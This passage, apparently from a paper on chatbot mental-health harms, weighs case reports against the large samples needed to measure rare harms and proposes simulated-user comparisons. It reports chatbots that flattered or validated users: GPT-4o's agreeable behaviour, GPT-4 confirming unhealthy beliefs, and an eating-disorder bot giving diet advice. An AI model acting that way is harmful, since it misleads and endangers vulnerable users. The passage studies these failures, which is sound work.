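A well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it came about. Maxwell's screenshots show that a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders gave diet advice, and Cass's account of the upgrade suggests how it became able to do so. OpenAI linked GPT-4o's agreeable behaviour to a particular change in training. Designers can act on both cases without knowing how many people were affected.

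Cases can't show how often a harm happens. Some claims in the 33 coordinated lawsuits may fail, and many people who were harmed will never sue. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. That estimate is little help in working out how often ChatGPT causes harm, because in a group that large, some people will die by suicide after using it even if it has no effect on them. Others may be alive because it persuaded them to call someone, and they don't appear in court records.

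Measuring a rare harm requires a very large number of users. If none of n users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Researchers would need to follow about 30,000 users without a single case to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Comparing two styles would take many more:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

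This is the number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 harmed user in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. No clinical trial will be that large, but companies already compare versions of their models on many users. They could record signs of harm as well as approval in those comparisons, provided they stopped as soon as one version looked dangerous.

These cases also don't show that the other style would have prevented the harm. A chatbot that never advised would not have given Maxwell diet targets, but it might have warmly reflected another user's wish to be thinner, as the scripted Tessa did with its praise. A CBT chatbot is supposed to test a delusion instead of confirming it, but the CBT instructions that Iftikhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 did not stop it from validating unhealthy beliefs.

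Simulated users could allow a fairer comparison of the replies each style produces. Researchers could have the same simulated vulnerable users talk to one model for many turns, once under directive instructions and once under nondirective ones. Clinicians could then judge the replies without knowing which instructions the model had received. They would need to score harmful advice and harmful agreement separately, because a single safety score could hide that a style reduced one and increased the other.
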